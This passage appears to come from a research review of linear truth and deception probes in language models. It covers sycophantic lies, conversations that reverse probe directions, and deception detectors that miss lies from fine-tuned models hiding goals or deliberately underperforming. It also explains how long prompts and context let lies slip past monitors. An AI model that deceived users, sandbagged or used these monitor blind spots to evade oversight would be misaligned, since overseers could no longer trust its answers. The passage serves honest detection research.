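In the sycophancy dataset, the model answers each multiple-choice science question twice. The second time, the question comes with an introduction from a user who claims expertise and states a preferred answer. A response counts as a lie if the model drops its original answer and adopts the user's. Each lie has an honest counterpart in which the user prefers the model's original answer. The model agrees with the user in both cases, so a probe can't succeed just by detecting agreement. The second dataset is the one described earlier, in which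 the model is prompted to pretend to be dishonest and true statements count as lies.

| Training data | Test data | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Definitional | Empirical | 0.99 |
| Any one of the five kinds of truth | Sycophantic or expectation-inverted lies | about 0.55 |
| Sycophantic lies | Definitional | 0.60 |
| Expectation-inverted lies | The five kinds of truth | about 0.28 |
| All datasets together | Each dataset | about as high as the best single-dataset probe |

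Probes trained on any of the five kinds transferred well to the other four and to some existing deception benchmarks, but not to the two lying datasets.

The score of 0.55 on expectation-inverted lies suggests that the instruction to pretend changes how the model encodes truth. If the model encoded truth in the usual way under this prompt, an ordinary truth probe would score close to 0, because the labels are reversed. If the probe tracked honesty as Ying and colleagues define it, it would score close to 1.

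The probes' failure on sycophancy may come partly from the test questions, which are harder than the simple claims in the training data and have a different format. The results of Poulis and colleagues suggest that both differences can hurt transfer. Testing the same probes on these questions without the user's opinion would show how much of the failure comes from sycophancy itself.

Across pairs of datasets, the Mahalanobis cosine similarity between the two probes explained 98% of the variance in transfer AUROC, while ordinary cosine similarity explained 56%. Such a close fit is expected from the derivation in the previous section. It links the transfer failures to the angles between the probes, but does not explain why training on sycophantic lies produces a probe at such a different angle.

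### Does failed transfer rule out a general direction?

A model can have a general truth direction even when probes trained on one dataset transfer poorly to another. In the negation example, the affirmative direction $(1, 1.5)$ fails on negated statements and the negated direction $(1, -1.5)$ fails on affirmative ones, but $(1, 0)$ works on both. Pairwise tests only try directions that come from single datasets, so they can all fail if each of these directions mixes a general component with a strong specific one. Several earlier studies took poor transfer between datasets, or low similarity between their probes, as evidence that models have no general truth direction, an inference that Ying and colleagues rightly reject.

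Training on several datasets together often finds a direction that training on one dataset misses. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect correct answers on five question-answering datasets. Probes trained on one dataset transferred to others with an AUROC of 0.39 to 0.66. Joint training raised this to between 0.73 and 0.91 in instruction-tuned models with at least 1 billion parameters.

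Vicidomini reports that, on a mixture of two fact datasets, the axis along which true and false statements differed most had an AUROC of 0.638, while a linear probe reached 0.841. Both methods score statements along a single direction, so the gap shows that a better direction was available. It does not establish Vicidomini's related conclusion that truth takes up more than one dimension.

The opposite inference is weak as well. A probe that works on every dataset does not prove that the model has one shared representation of truth. Let $d_1, \dots, d_k$ be the mean differences for $k$ datasets. As long as they are linearly independent, some vector $w$ satisfies $w \cdot d_i = 1$ for all of them. This is possible even if the $d_i$ are all at right angles and have nothing in common, because

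$$w = \sum_i \frac{d_i}{\lVert d_i \rVert^2}$$

does the job. Ying and colleagues had ten datasets and 8,192 dimensions, so there was plenty of room for such a sum. How high its AUROC would be depends on the variance within each class. Their joint probe therefore proves that a common direction exists for these ten datasets, but it may be a combination of separate parts.

Testing a direction on a kind of data left out of training is a harder test, because a direction that is only a sum of dataset-specific parts would have no part for the new data. Bürger and colleagues passed this test with held-out topics, and in 2024 Junteng Liu and colleagues reported success on new tasks after training on more than 40 datasets. Ying and colleagues warn that even a broadly trained detector may miss a new type of deception.

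### Erasing truth directions

To separate shared directions from specific ones, Ying and colleagues fitted a probe on all datasets, removed its direction from the activations, fitted another probe to what was left, and repeated. The first five directions all worked across domains. The first one's accuracy ranged from 0.85 on logical statements to 1.00 on a dataset about insider trading. After removing the shared directions, they fitted probes to single domains. Most of these probes were accurate on their own domain and near chance on the others. Highly specific truth directions therefore exist even for domains whose ordinary probes transfer almost perfectly to one another.

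The number five may overstate how many separate truth features there are. Removing a probe's direction removes all of the mean difference between true and false statements only if the direction is parallel to that difference, which it usually isn't. The next probe can pick up what remains of the same feature.

In a second experiment, Ying and colleagues used LEACE, a method that removes all the information a linear probe could use to recognise one kind of truth. They then trained new probes on the other kinds. These probes still worked perfectly on their own data, but each transferred to some kinds and failed on others. When they fitted a model of overlapping subspaces to the results, it assigned the most capacity to subspaces shared by three to six domains. This favours several partly shared directions over a single one that covers every domain.

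### Steering with general and specific directions

Ying and colleagues also steered an 8B Llama model with these directions while it answered 1,024 factual questions. They measured the log probability of the correct answer minus that of a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. Domain-specific directions increased this gap by 0.05 on average, and the general direction reduced it by 0.07. Both effects are small, since a change of 0.05 makes the correct answer about 5% more likely relative to the wrong one.

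They suggest that the general direction may be a sum of specific ones and that only the specific ones influence the output. But the test also favoured the specific directions, since most of them came from factual data and all the questions were factual. The general direction came partly from data on sycophancy, and the direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm than the general one.

In Marks and Tegmark's steering experiments, extracting a direction from more varied statements sometimes strengthened its effect and sometimes weakened it. An effect of 1 means that the model treats false statements as fully true. Adding negated city statements to the extraction data raised the effect of the difference-in-means direction from 0.77 to 0.85 in LLaMA-2-13B and from 0.58 to 0.81 in the 70B model. But adding "smaller than" statements to "larger than" ones lowered the effect from 0.71 to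 0.26 in the 13B model, even though probes trained on both kinds classified the vocabulary statements more accurately.

### Base and chat models

Ying and colleagues fitted separate probes in base models, which are trained only to predict text, and in chat models, which are trained further to act as assistants. They fitted the probes on the definitional, empirical, logical and fictional statements and tested them on sycophantic lies. The AUROC was 0.74 in both the 70B and 8B Llama base models, but 0.62 and 0.59, respectively, in the chat versions. The probe directions for sycophancy and for other kinds of truth were also less similar in the chat models. Two Qwen models showed the same pattern, but only when the probes had a stronger penalty on weight size.

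Base models score 0.74, so the difficulty and format of the questions can't fully explain the failure in chat models. Ying and colleagues suggest that this shift may explain why chat models are more sycophantic than base models. That is still a conjecture, because the same training could change the geometry and the behaviour independently. Testing it would require reversing the shift in a chat model and measuring whether the model then gives in to users less often.

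## Reading a direction in longer prompts and over a conversation

In most of the experiments so far, the statement was the whole prompt, and the probe read the activation at its last token. In a conversation, other text comes before and after the statement. A token's activation in a language model can depend on earlier tokens but not on later ones, so small talk added after a false claim leaves the claim's activations unchanged. But a probe that reads the last token of the prompt now reads a token from the small talk, which may carry little information about the claim. Text before the claim can change the claim's activations, so the same words may get a different score.

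### When the false claim comes earlier

Truth directions did well in early tests on dialogue. Bürger and colleagues trained their classifier on simple statements and used it to detect lies told by LLaMA3-8B-Instruct in 52 scenarios. It was right 95% of the time, compared with 79% for logistic regression. But these conversations all ended with the true or false answer, which made the last token a good place to read the direction.

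Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, put 5,202 true and false statements into three short conversation formats, each ending with the assistant's claim. They then made a longer version of each format by adding small talk after the claim, so the claim no longer came last. They scripted the assistant's messages, so "lie" here means a false statement. The probes read the last token and were tested on a topic that was not in their training data.

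Probes trained on bare statements transferred well to the short conversations in both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Ministral-8B-Instruct, with higher accuracy in Ministral. They did very poorly on the longer conversations in both models. Neither training on a short conversation format instead of bare statements nor using the classifier of Bürger and colleagues fixed this.

Ending every training and test conversation with a fixed question about whether the conversation contains a lie greatly improved transfer from short to long conversations for all three formats in both models. Transfer between the short formats got slightly worse. A control phrase with an instruction to count letters helped less, but was still better than no phrase. So part of the gain comes from ending every prompt with the same words. The rest seems to come from the question about lies, which may lead the model to carry information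 about the earlier claim forward to the last token.

The phrase also has to be in the inputs used to extract the direction. Poulis and colleagues found that simple instructions to judge whether a statement is correct change the geometry of truth probes and how well they generalize. Adding a phrase to the input of an existing monitor could therefore make the monitor worse.

To measure accuracy, Ichmoukhamedov and Martens centred the activations, subtracting the average for each format and topic before applying the probe. This removes any uniform shift in the scores, so a misplaced threshold alone cannot explain the failure on longer conversations. But a monitor applied to a single conversation has no such average to subtract. Even with many conversations, the average depends on what fraction of the claims are false. If half are false, the average lies midway between the true and false groups,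 where the threshold should be. If only 5% are false, it lies close to the true group, and the monitor would flag many true claims. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens suggest finding a way to infer the right centre or training a separate offset for each format.

Chat formatting alone can cause such a shift. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, applied probes trained on bare statements to statements inside a chat template. The scores shifted, but the AUROC was still 0.92 at layer 56 of Llama 3.3 70B and 0.99 at layer 24 of Qwen 3 8B. In the Llama model, the AUROC fell to chance at layers 24 to 30, so the ranking held only in deeper layers.

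### Reading every token

A monitor can also score every token and combine the results. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) compared several ways of doing this in Llama-3.3-70B. Probes that used only the last token consistently did poorly, while those that averaged over all tokens, or learned how much weight to give each one, did best.

Averaging token scores fails when the prompt is very long. Suppose a harmful request takes up 100 tokens that each score 5, and all other tokens score 0. In a 200-token prompt the average is 2.5, but in a 900,000-token prompt it is about 0.0006.

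Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, found that averaging a probe's scores over tokens can hide cyberattack requests in long prompts. A linear probe that used this average, trained without long prompts, missed 13.69% of short attacks and 99.13% of long ones. A linear probe trained the same way, but scored by the highest moving average of its token scores, missed only 1.73% of long attacks, so the direction could still detect the request. However, false alarms on long harmless prompts rose from 0.5% to 13.55%, since a prompt with hundreds of thousands of tokens has many chances to produce one high score. A nonlinear probe that took the maximum over weighted ten-token windows balanced the two errors better, missing 3.03% of long attacks and raising false alarms on only 1.23% of long harmless prompts.

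### When earlier text changes the score

None of this helps if earlier text has changed the activations of the claim itself. Some change is desirable, because context can affect whether a sentence is true. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, tested this with school science questions. They placed premises, such as "New York is in the northern hemisphere", before a proposed answer. One of their probes, a logistic regression on Llama-2-7B trained without premises, gave answers an average probability of 0.50 without premises, 0.78 after supporting premises and 0.24 after contradicting ones.

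However, irrelevant text also moved this probe's output. Unrelated premises moved it 0.90 times as far as relevant ones did, and strings of random characters moved it 1.04 times as far. For a probe trained with premises in the prompt, the figures were 0.58 and 0.52. A direction extracted from isolated sentences can therefore respond strongly to the mere presence of other text, and extracting it in context reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

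*How Context Shapes Truth* (Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma, 2026) compared truth directions extracted with and without context in four models. The two directions were roughly at right angles in early layers and converged in the middle ones. Context that contradicted what the model had learned in training changed the geometry more than context that agreed with it.

### Opposite day

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* that a conversation can reverse the order of the scores for true and false answers. The researchers, at Google DeepMind, mainly studied Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model. They had a language model write yes/no questions and then rewrite each one so the opposite answer was correct. This made "yes" and "no" correct equally often, so a probe could not succeed by detecting one of the two words.

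They gave Gemma each question twice, once with each answer already filled in, and recorded the activation at the answer token. Logistic regression on generic questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, gave them a factuality direction. To track it through a conversation, they added the test questions after each turn and computed a margin:

$$\text{margin} = \sum_i \left[\phi(q_i, a_i^{+}) - \phi(q_i, a_i^{-})\right]$$

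Here $\phi$ is the probe's score before conversion to a probability, $a_i^{+}$ is the factual answer to question $q_i$, and $a_i^{-}$ is the other answer. A context that raises both scores equally leaves the margin unchanged, so a shifted threshold can't produce a negative margin. A negative margin means the non-factual answers score higher overall, though a few large reversals could outweigh many small differences where the factual answer scores higher.

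The first test used a prompt of three exchanges. The user says it is opposite day and asks for the opposite of every real answer, and two examples of inverted answers follow. The margin between factual and non-factual answers shrank substantially after the announcement and was negative after the examples. An ethics direction reversed in the same way, and both results also appeared in Qwen3 14B, with more noise.

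Lampinen and colleagues suspected that the factuality direction might be tracking expected behaviour, because in ordinary prompts the factual answer is also the answer the model is supposed to give. They therefore refitted the direction with opposite-day versions of the generic questions added to the training set, still labelling each answer by the facts. Adding negated statements to a truth probe's training data follows the same idea. They used the refitted direction for the conversations that followed.

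### Reversal during a conversation

In two conversations, the retrained direction's margin stayed roughly the same for generic questions but became negative for questions about the conversation's own subject. One was a previously published dialogue about whether the model is conscious. The other was a role-play in which the model praises the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god.

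Gemma's answers changed in much the same way. The table shows how often it answered correctly in each context.

| Questions | No earlier conversation | Opposite day | After the consciousness dialogue | After the chakras dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | not tested |
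| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | not tested | 0% |

A lie detector using this direction would have missed the false answers, because the direction rated them as factual just when the model had started to give them. A check on general facts would not have revealed the problem.

Both dialogues were finished scripts that Lampinen and colleagues replayed as though Gemma had written them. They got a similar result when they held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself, keeping the user's messages as close to the original as they could.

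Choosing another layer doesn't solve the problem. The reversal appeared about a third of the way through the model, as soon as a probe could reliably read factuality, and persisted through the later layers, whereas the reversal with negated statements had disappeared by the middle layers. The effect did vary with model size. The reversal was somewhat weaker in the 12B version of Gemma, and the 4B version showed little change, perhaps because the smallest model makes less use of context.

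Some concept directions keep their sign over long conversations. *Don't Ask* (2026) tested probes for wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity in eight models, by instructing each model to take on one extreme or the other. In turns 2 to 10, the probes still ranked the two extremes in the right order for all 32 combinations of model and concept, and the difference was significant in 31. The gap between extremes narrowed for interest, from 3.2 to 2.4 standard deviations, and for impulsivity, from 2.5 to 1.9.

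The effect of steering can also reverse. Lampinen and colleagues fitted another direction, this time at the token before the answer, that predicted whether the correct answer was "yes". With no earlier conversation, adding it made Gemma more likely to answer "yes" to the chakra questions. After the chakras dialogue, adding it made Gemma more likely to answer "no". For the consciousness questions, the effect was similar with and without the dialogue. Steering that works in one long conversation may therefore not work in another.

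### Belief, role or a mislabelled direction

These results may mean that the conversation changed what the model represents as true. Lampinen and colleagues prefer the interpretation that the model is playing a role and its activations follow the role. Alternatively, the direction may never have tracked factuality, even after the retraining.

The best evidence for role-play comes from a scripted argument in which two copies of a language model debate whether they are conscious. After a few turns, the factuality scores swung back and forth depending on which side was speaking, whereas a lasting change of belief would not reverse with every message. In another test, at the end of the chakras dialogue, the user tells the model that it has been under evaluation, and the model criticises its earlier answers. That single exchange moved the scores much of the way back, although the margin did not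 become positive again.

A model's position along a persona-related direction shifts about as quickly. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) extracted a direction that separates a chat model's usual assistant persona from other characters. Activations stayed near the assistant end in conversations about coding and writing, but drifted away in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. The content of the latest user message accounted for 53–77% of the variance in where the next response fell along this direction. The study did not test Gemma 3 or measure factuality, so it shows only that such conversations shift the persona.

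Stories had much less effect than the dialogues. Gemma's factuality scores barely changed after it had apparently written a story about a civilisation inside the sun, and changed somewhat more after a story about a conscious language model with Gemma's name. This fits the role-play explanation, since a narrator doesn't speak as the character. But both stories were plainly fiction, and claims marked as invented may have less effect on the model.

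Playing a role isn't always enough to reverse a truth direction, though. Sturgeon and colleagues prompted Llama 3.3 70B to act as historical figures such as Darwin and scored false claims that the figure would have accepted, for example that light travels through an invisible aether. The model stayed in character on every question about its identity, but these claims still scored close to false claims the figure would have rejected. Fine-tuning the model on in-character answers raised the scores of the claims the figure would have accepted by only 0.05, on a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1.

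Who speaks the claim probably doesn't explain the difference. Sturgeon and colleagues placed the claim in the user's message, whereas Lampinen and colleagues scored the assistant's answers, but Sturgeon and colleagues got much the same results when they scored claims in the assistant's message. The dialogues with Gemma differ in that the assistant had already made a series of related claims. Schouten and colleagues found signs that instruction-tuned models tend to treat earlier assertions as true, even when these conflict with the model's own assessment. They also showed that such premises have a causal effect. When they moved the activations of a stated premise toward "false" in Llama-2-13B, the probability their probes gave to conclusions that followed from it fell by up to about ten percentage points. On this account, the scores in the chakras dialogue reflect what would be true if the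 assistant's earlier claims were true, so represented truth does change, but only within the conversation.

Some of the consciousness questions are also ambiguous. "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective experiences) may refer to Gemma or to the character Gemma is playing, and for a conscious character the right answer is yes. Even a direction that tracked truth perfectly could therefore reverse on these questions. The chakra questions are less ambiguous in this way.

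The retraining produced a direction that works both in ordinary prompts and on opposite day, but the direction could still be mislabelled. As with truth probes trained on several datasets, this result doesn't prove that the direction captures a single shared feature. It might track the answer that the current speaker would sincerely give. On opposite day, the speaker's real opinion stays the same while the answers are inverted. In the chakras dialogue, the speaker's opinion changes on chakras but not on general facts. Such a direction would produce the pattern that Lampinen and colleagues found, and it would be hard to distinguish from a factuality direction in a model playing a role.

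### Telling the explanations apart

Researchers would need to fit a probe on such conversations to find out whether the model still encodes the facts somewhere. Fitting it only on questions about the subject would not settle this, because the old direction with its sign flipped would already classify them well. The probe would have to work on generic and subject questions together, in a conversation left out of its training data. If it did, the model would still be encoding the facts separately from what its character claims, which would be evidence against a change of belief.

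Changing the source of the claims would help separate role-play from the effect of earlier assertions. The same statements about chakras could appear in the assistant's own messages or in an article that the user pastes in and presents as factual. If the scores reverse in both cases, the reversal doesn't require role-play. Asking whether "Gemma 3", rather than "you", has experiences would make the consciousness questions less ambiguous.

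A model that has taken on a false belief should defend it and reason from it, so its behaviour offers further evidence. Sturgeon and colleagues challenged models' false claims and asked questions that depended on them. The version of Llama fine-tuned to play historical figures defended its character's false beliefs 14.2% of the time and reasoned from them 34.5% of the time. A model with emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of harmful examples leads to broadly harmful behaviour, defended false claims 56% of the time and reasoned from them 82% of the time. Its truth scores for falsehoods about historical atrocities also rose by 0.28. Similar tests after the chakras dialogue would show which of these two models Gemma resembles.

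*Knowledge After Collapse* (2026) describes a complementary test, which edits the conversation after a model has adopted a false answer and checks whether the correct answer returns. The paper notes that even if it does, locating an internal representation of the fact takes separate evidence. Lampinen and colleagues' factuality direction can't provide causal evidence for such a representation, because they read it after the answer was already in place. A causal test would have to change the activations before Gemma answers and check whether its answer changes.

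## Deception detectors that fail outside their training data

A deception monitor is meant to catch lies that a model tells on its own initiative. Models rarely tell such lies in the laboratory, so researchers usually train the detector on lies they have asked for and hope it will also catch unprompted ones. The detector tends to work on lies that resemble its training examples, but on some other kinds it scores honest answers as more deceptive than lies.

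### Training on instructed lies

The usual training method builds on the honest and dishonest instructions of Zou and colleagues, and Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues adapted it for deception in 2025. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps. The experimenter inserts a simple statement, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth", as the model's response. The system prompt before the conversation tells the model to pretend to be an honest person in one copy and a deceptive person in the other. The experimenter then trains a logistic regression to distinguish the two copies using the activations of the response tokens, leaving out the last five so that the classification can't depend on whether the sentence turns out to be true.

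Both copies contain the same words, so the positive examples do not have to be lies. The label records only which instruction the model received. The method therefore assumes that a model represents the intention to deceive in much the same way whether or not it has been told to deceive.

In early work, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their deception probe reached an AUROC above 0.96 on tests where a model conceals insider trading or deliberately underperforms. They also reported that it caught at least 96% of deceptive responses with 1% false alarms, but *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) found a mistake in how the released code set the threshold. Correcting it lowered the detection rate to 73.2%. The probe also flags harmless fiction and role-play.

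### Liars' Bench

In 2025 Kieron Kretschmar and colleagues released Liars' Bench, which covers a wider range of lies. It contains 72,863 honest and lying responses from four open models, divided into seven datasets. A false statement counts as a lie only if the model consistently asserts the opposite when it has no reason to lie.

The benchmark's main probe is trained on the instruction pairs from Zou and colleagues and averages activations over the response. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) compare this probe's published scores on Llama-3.3-70B, taken at layer 20 of 80, with the scores of a probe they trained the same way at layer 40.

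| Dataset | What the model lies about | AUROC at layer 20 | AUROC at layer 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing game | Itself, for example whether it is human | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Instructed deception | Facts about the world | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Insider trading | Its use of inside information | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Harm-pressure choice | The answer to a hazardous multiple-choice question | 0.41 | 0.68 |
| Harm-pressure knowledge report | Whether it knows the answer to a hazardous question | 0.12 | 0.94 |
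| Gender secret | Whether it knows the user's gender | 0.45 | 0.52 |

The seventh dataset comes from models fine-tuned to answer falsely when a trigger appears. On the knowledge reports, the layer-20 probe scored 0.12, while a probe trained on the benchmark itself scored 0.97. Moving to layer 40 fixes the low score on the knowledge reports but creates a new failure on insider trading. The layer-40 probe still flags none of the 139 false knowledge reports at the benchmark's threshold, which is set to flag 1% of answers to ordinary instructions.

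Probing a deeper layer doesn't always help. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, trained five kinds of probe for Mistral-Small-3.1-24B on outright fabrications from another dataset, DolusChat. On the knowledge reports, all five had an AUROC between 0.12 and 0.19 at both a fifth and two thirds of the model's depth. A probe trained on half of the knowledge reports and tested on the rest reached about 0.95 at either depth. On the harm-pressure choices, going deeper lowered the AUROC of logistic regression from 0.64 to 0.31.

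### Why the knowledge reports come out reversed

Moustafa and colleagues infer that the model's representation of a fabrication is the reverse of its representation of a false denial of knowledge. A simpler explanation is the wording of the replies. According to Al Zami and colleagues, Llama denies knowing the answer in 125 of its 139 lies in this dataset, but in only 135 of the 2,000 honest replies. Checking only whether a reply denies knowledge gives an AUROC of 0.916. Any direction on which "I don't know" scores low will therefore have an AUROC close to 0.08, whether or not it is related to lying. Similarly, a probe trained on this dataset could score above 0.9 just by recognising denials.

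To remove this confound, Al Zami and colleagues compared 78 lies with 112 honest replies that all read "I do not know the answer." The layer-40 probe's AUROC fell from 0.936 to 0.779, only a little above the 0.733 that the top 2.5% of random directions exceeded. The lies and honest replies also answer different questions, so some of the remaining signal may come from the topic.

They then built a direction for knowledge itself. They took 60 questions the model can answer and 60 that nobody can, inserted the same denial after each, and computed the difference in means. This direction scored 0.793 on the identically worded replies in Llama and 0.840 in Mistral. It barely beat random directions in Qwen2.5-72B and did not beat them on a small sample from Gemma-3-27B. On Gemma's instructed deception, it usually ranked honest answers above lies, with an AUROC of 0.277.

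Al Zami and colleagues also tested a direction computed as the difference in means between deceptive and honest characters played by the model. In Llama, its AUROC averaged 0.916 across datasets, against 0.732 for probes trained on one dataset and tested on the others. It also beat those probes in Mistral and Gemma, but in Qwen it averaged only 0.453 and scored 0.187 on the knowledge reports. On the identically worded replies in Llama, it did no better than random directions, so much of its success on Llama's knowledge reports probably came from the wording too.

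### Instructed and spontaneous deception

Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, tested transfer between instructed and spontaneous deception, in both directions, in Llama-3.1-70B. Every system prompt described a scenario and stated a relevant fact. The instructed prompts also told the model to be honest or to deceive, while the spontaneous prompts only gave it an incentive to deceive. A language model judged which spontaneous answers were deceptive.

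| Training data | Test data | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed | Instructed | 1.000 |
| Spontaneous | Instructed | 0.999 |
| Spontaneous | Spontaneous | 0.981 |
| Instructed | Spontaneous | 0.918 |

Luikham suggests that spontaneous deception leaves subtler traces, so a probe that learns to find them generalizes better. The asymmetry may also arise simply because instructed lies are easier to detect. By the transfer formula, AUROCs of 0.918 and 0.981 correspond to separations of 1.97 and 2.93, and their ratio gives a similarity to the best probe of about 0.67. If the similarity is also 0.67 in the other direction, an AUROC of 0.999 on instructed lies requires a best possible separation of only about 6.5, which gives an AUROC of 1.000 when rounded. The scores are therefore compatible with equal similarity in both directions. This calculation is rough because it assumes that activations vary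 within each class in the same way in both settings.

The ability to distinguish kinds of deception transferred much worse. A classifier trained on instructed data to distinguish honesty, fabrication and omission recognised 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of omissions. The advantage reversed for steering, where directions from instructed deception generally had the stronger effect.

Other tests give less reason to trust training data made by instructing models to lie. The detector in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) separated prompted lies from truthful responses almost perfectly, but at its working threshold it flagged only 9% of spontaneous lies in an 8B model and 2% in a 70B model. The missed lies are subtle, according to the paper. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), adding training data lowered the average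 AUROC on unseen kinds of lie by 0.015–0.028. This may be because the extra examples trained the probe to detect the request to lie, which the new cases lack.

Detectors also do poorly on lies that a model learned in fine-tuning. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to hide a behaviour or belief. They kept only lies where the model's written reasoning showed that it knew the truth, because many models in earlier tests may not hold the beliefs they supposedly lie about. The instruction-pair probe's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers) fell from 0.85 on prompted lies to 0.52 on these trained ones, where 0.5 is chance. Its AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so a misplaced threshold accounts for part of the loss. Fine-tuning may not be the main cause, because the probe also did poorly when a system prompt made the original models hide the user's gender.

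### When truth and compliance share a label

A probe can also fail because its training labels fit two concepts equally well. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) demonstrates this with a game. The system prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and a user asks for it. The model is supposed to tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite.

| User | Truth label: the secret bit | Compliance label: the answer the model is supposed to give |
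|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

Suppose a researcher trains a truth probe on ally conversations only, because those are the ones where the model can be expected to be honest. The two labels are identical there, so training a compliance probe would give exactly the same weights. With rivals the labels are opposites, and reversing the labels turns an AUROC of $a$ into $1 - a$. For the same probe on rival conversations,

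$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{truth}} + \text{AUROC}_{\text{compliance}} = 1$$

A truth score of 0.1 is therefore also a compliance score of 0.9. The probe may have learned compliance, and the model may still represent the truth.

Training on all four rows separates the labels, because they disagree in half the cases. A probe that follows the compliant answer gets every rival row wrong. The probe also can't succeed by combining the compliant answer with the user's identity, because the bit equals the answer for allies and its opposite for rivals, and no weighted sum of the two can express that. Jayabahu notes that adding negated statements to a truth probe's training data works the same way.

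Jayabahu used reinforcement learning to train Gemma-2-9B to play the game, and the trained model lied to rivals in every test. At the final layer, truth probes trained on ally conversations had an average AUROC of 0.006 on rival conversations. Probes trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000. These probes had about twice as many training examples, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of separating the labels. Their score still shows that the activations contained the secret bit.

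The shared labels don't determine which concept a probe learns. Two other models learned to give rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, and their ally-trained probes scored 0.815 and 0.969 for truth. In Llama-3.1-8B, the outcome depended on the training prompt. Jayabahu trained one probe under a reference prompt and froze it, and refitted another under a reworded prompt. Both were 100% accurate on ally conversations with the reworded prompt. On rival conversations, the frozen probe had an AUROC of 0.986 and the refitted probe 0.080. Researchers normally judge a frozen probe against a refitted one, but here the refitted probe's labels left the concept ambiguous.

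The same problem can affect instruction pairs when the model writes its own responses. Let $d_h$ be how often it lies under the honest instruction and $d_d$ how often it lies under the deceptive one. With equal numbers of each instruction, the label "told to deceive" agrees with the label "lied" in a share of cases equal to

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[(1 - d_h) + d_d\right]$$

If the model lies 5% of the time under the honest instruction and 85% under the deceptive one, the label for the instruction and the label for whether the model lied agree in 90% of cases. The probe can learn the difference only from the other 10%, and a model that always obeys produces no such cases. The two labels also disagree on the expectation-inverted statements of Ying and colleagues, where telling the truth goes against the instruction.

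These results come from a simple game that states the bit in the prompt, so the probe may be reading a stored copy. In a version where Gemma had to work out the bit, a probe trained on both kinds of conversation stayed at chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 in later layers, which makes simple copying less likely. But Gemma was following instructions in that version and often failed to lie. Jayabahu doesn't show that this ambiguity caused any of the published failures. The remedy also requires labelled examples of the model lying, which an operator may not have.

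### The case for targeted detectors

If lies differ this much, an operator could train a separate detector for each kind. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 instruction-pair probes on Gemma-2-9B, varying the prompts, facts, layer and tokens. The choice of prompts explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, compared with 2.5% for the choice of facts. They wrote prompt pairs for 16 types of deception, such as concealment, bluffing and lying under pressure, and tested the probes on ten datasets.

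| Probe | Mean AUROC over ten datasets |
|---|---|
| Standard honest and deceptive prompts | 0.689 |
| One probe, chosen for its average on validation data | 0.721 |
| Best type-specific probe for each dataset, chosen afterwards | 0.797 |

The last figure is too optimistic, because the best of 16 probes on a test set will look good partly by luck. But luck isn't the whole explanation, since the probe that Natarajan and colleagues found best on one half of a dataset was also best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance. On artificial datasets, each built around one type of deception, the matching probe beat the standard one in 12 of 16 cases. It ranked among the top three in only eight, so naming the type in advance doesn't reliably identify the best probe. Cooney and colleagues also tried training on these more varied prompts, and median balanced accuracy on prompted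 lies across their models fell from 0.84 to 0.81.

Mixing kinds of lie in the training data may even make a detector worse. Moustafa and colleagues compared training on fabrications, omissions, exaggerations and a mixture of all three, and the mixture was not the best choice on any dataset. They propose specialised probes with a mechanism that sends each input to the right one, but that mechanism would also have to work on unfamiliar lies.

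### The case for one general detector

Operators often can't predict how a model will lie, and a general detector wouldn't require them to. Detectors trained on small mixtures may have failed only because their training data was too limited. Moustafa and colleagues used 1,000 examples, whereas *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) used 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources. Nearly all the lies in these transcripts contradict a well-known fact or something earlier in the transcript, which makes them easy to label. Some of the paper's probes are also more flexible than a single direction, including a small neural network that reads several layers and many tokens at once.

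They tested these probes on lies that nobody could recognise from the text alone. Eight fine-tuned models, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues, denied having a hidden goal. The probes' AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of these models, 0.81 and 0.83 for the two that conceal the user's gender, and 0.63 for one that deliberately fails at mathematics. Hollinsworth and colleagues give evidence that this model may not believe it has the goal when asked. The probes also detected false answers to politically sensitive questions in models developed in China, with an AUROC of at least 0.98 in all but the smallest model.

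However, the broad training data may explain only part of the probes' success. After each denial, Hollinsworth and colleagues asked "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the probe's score for "Yes" with its score for "No". Using the model's own probabilities for the two answers, without a probe, worked about as well on the hidden goals (median AUROC of 0.913, against 0.908 with the probe). They also trained a new probe for each fine-tuned model, so the results don't show that one frozen probe would work on all of them.

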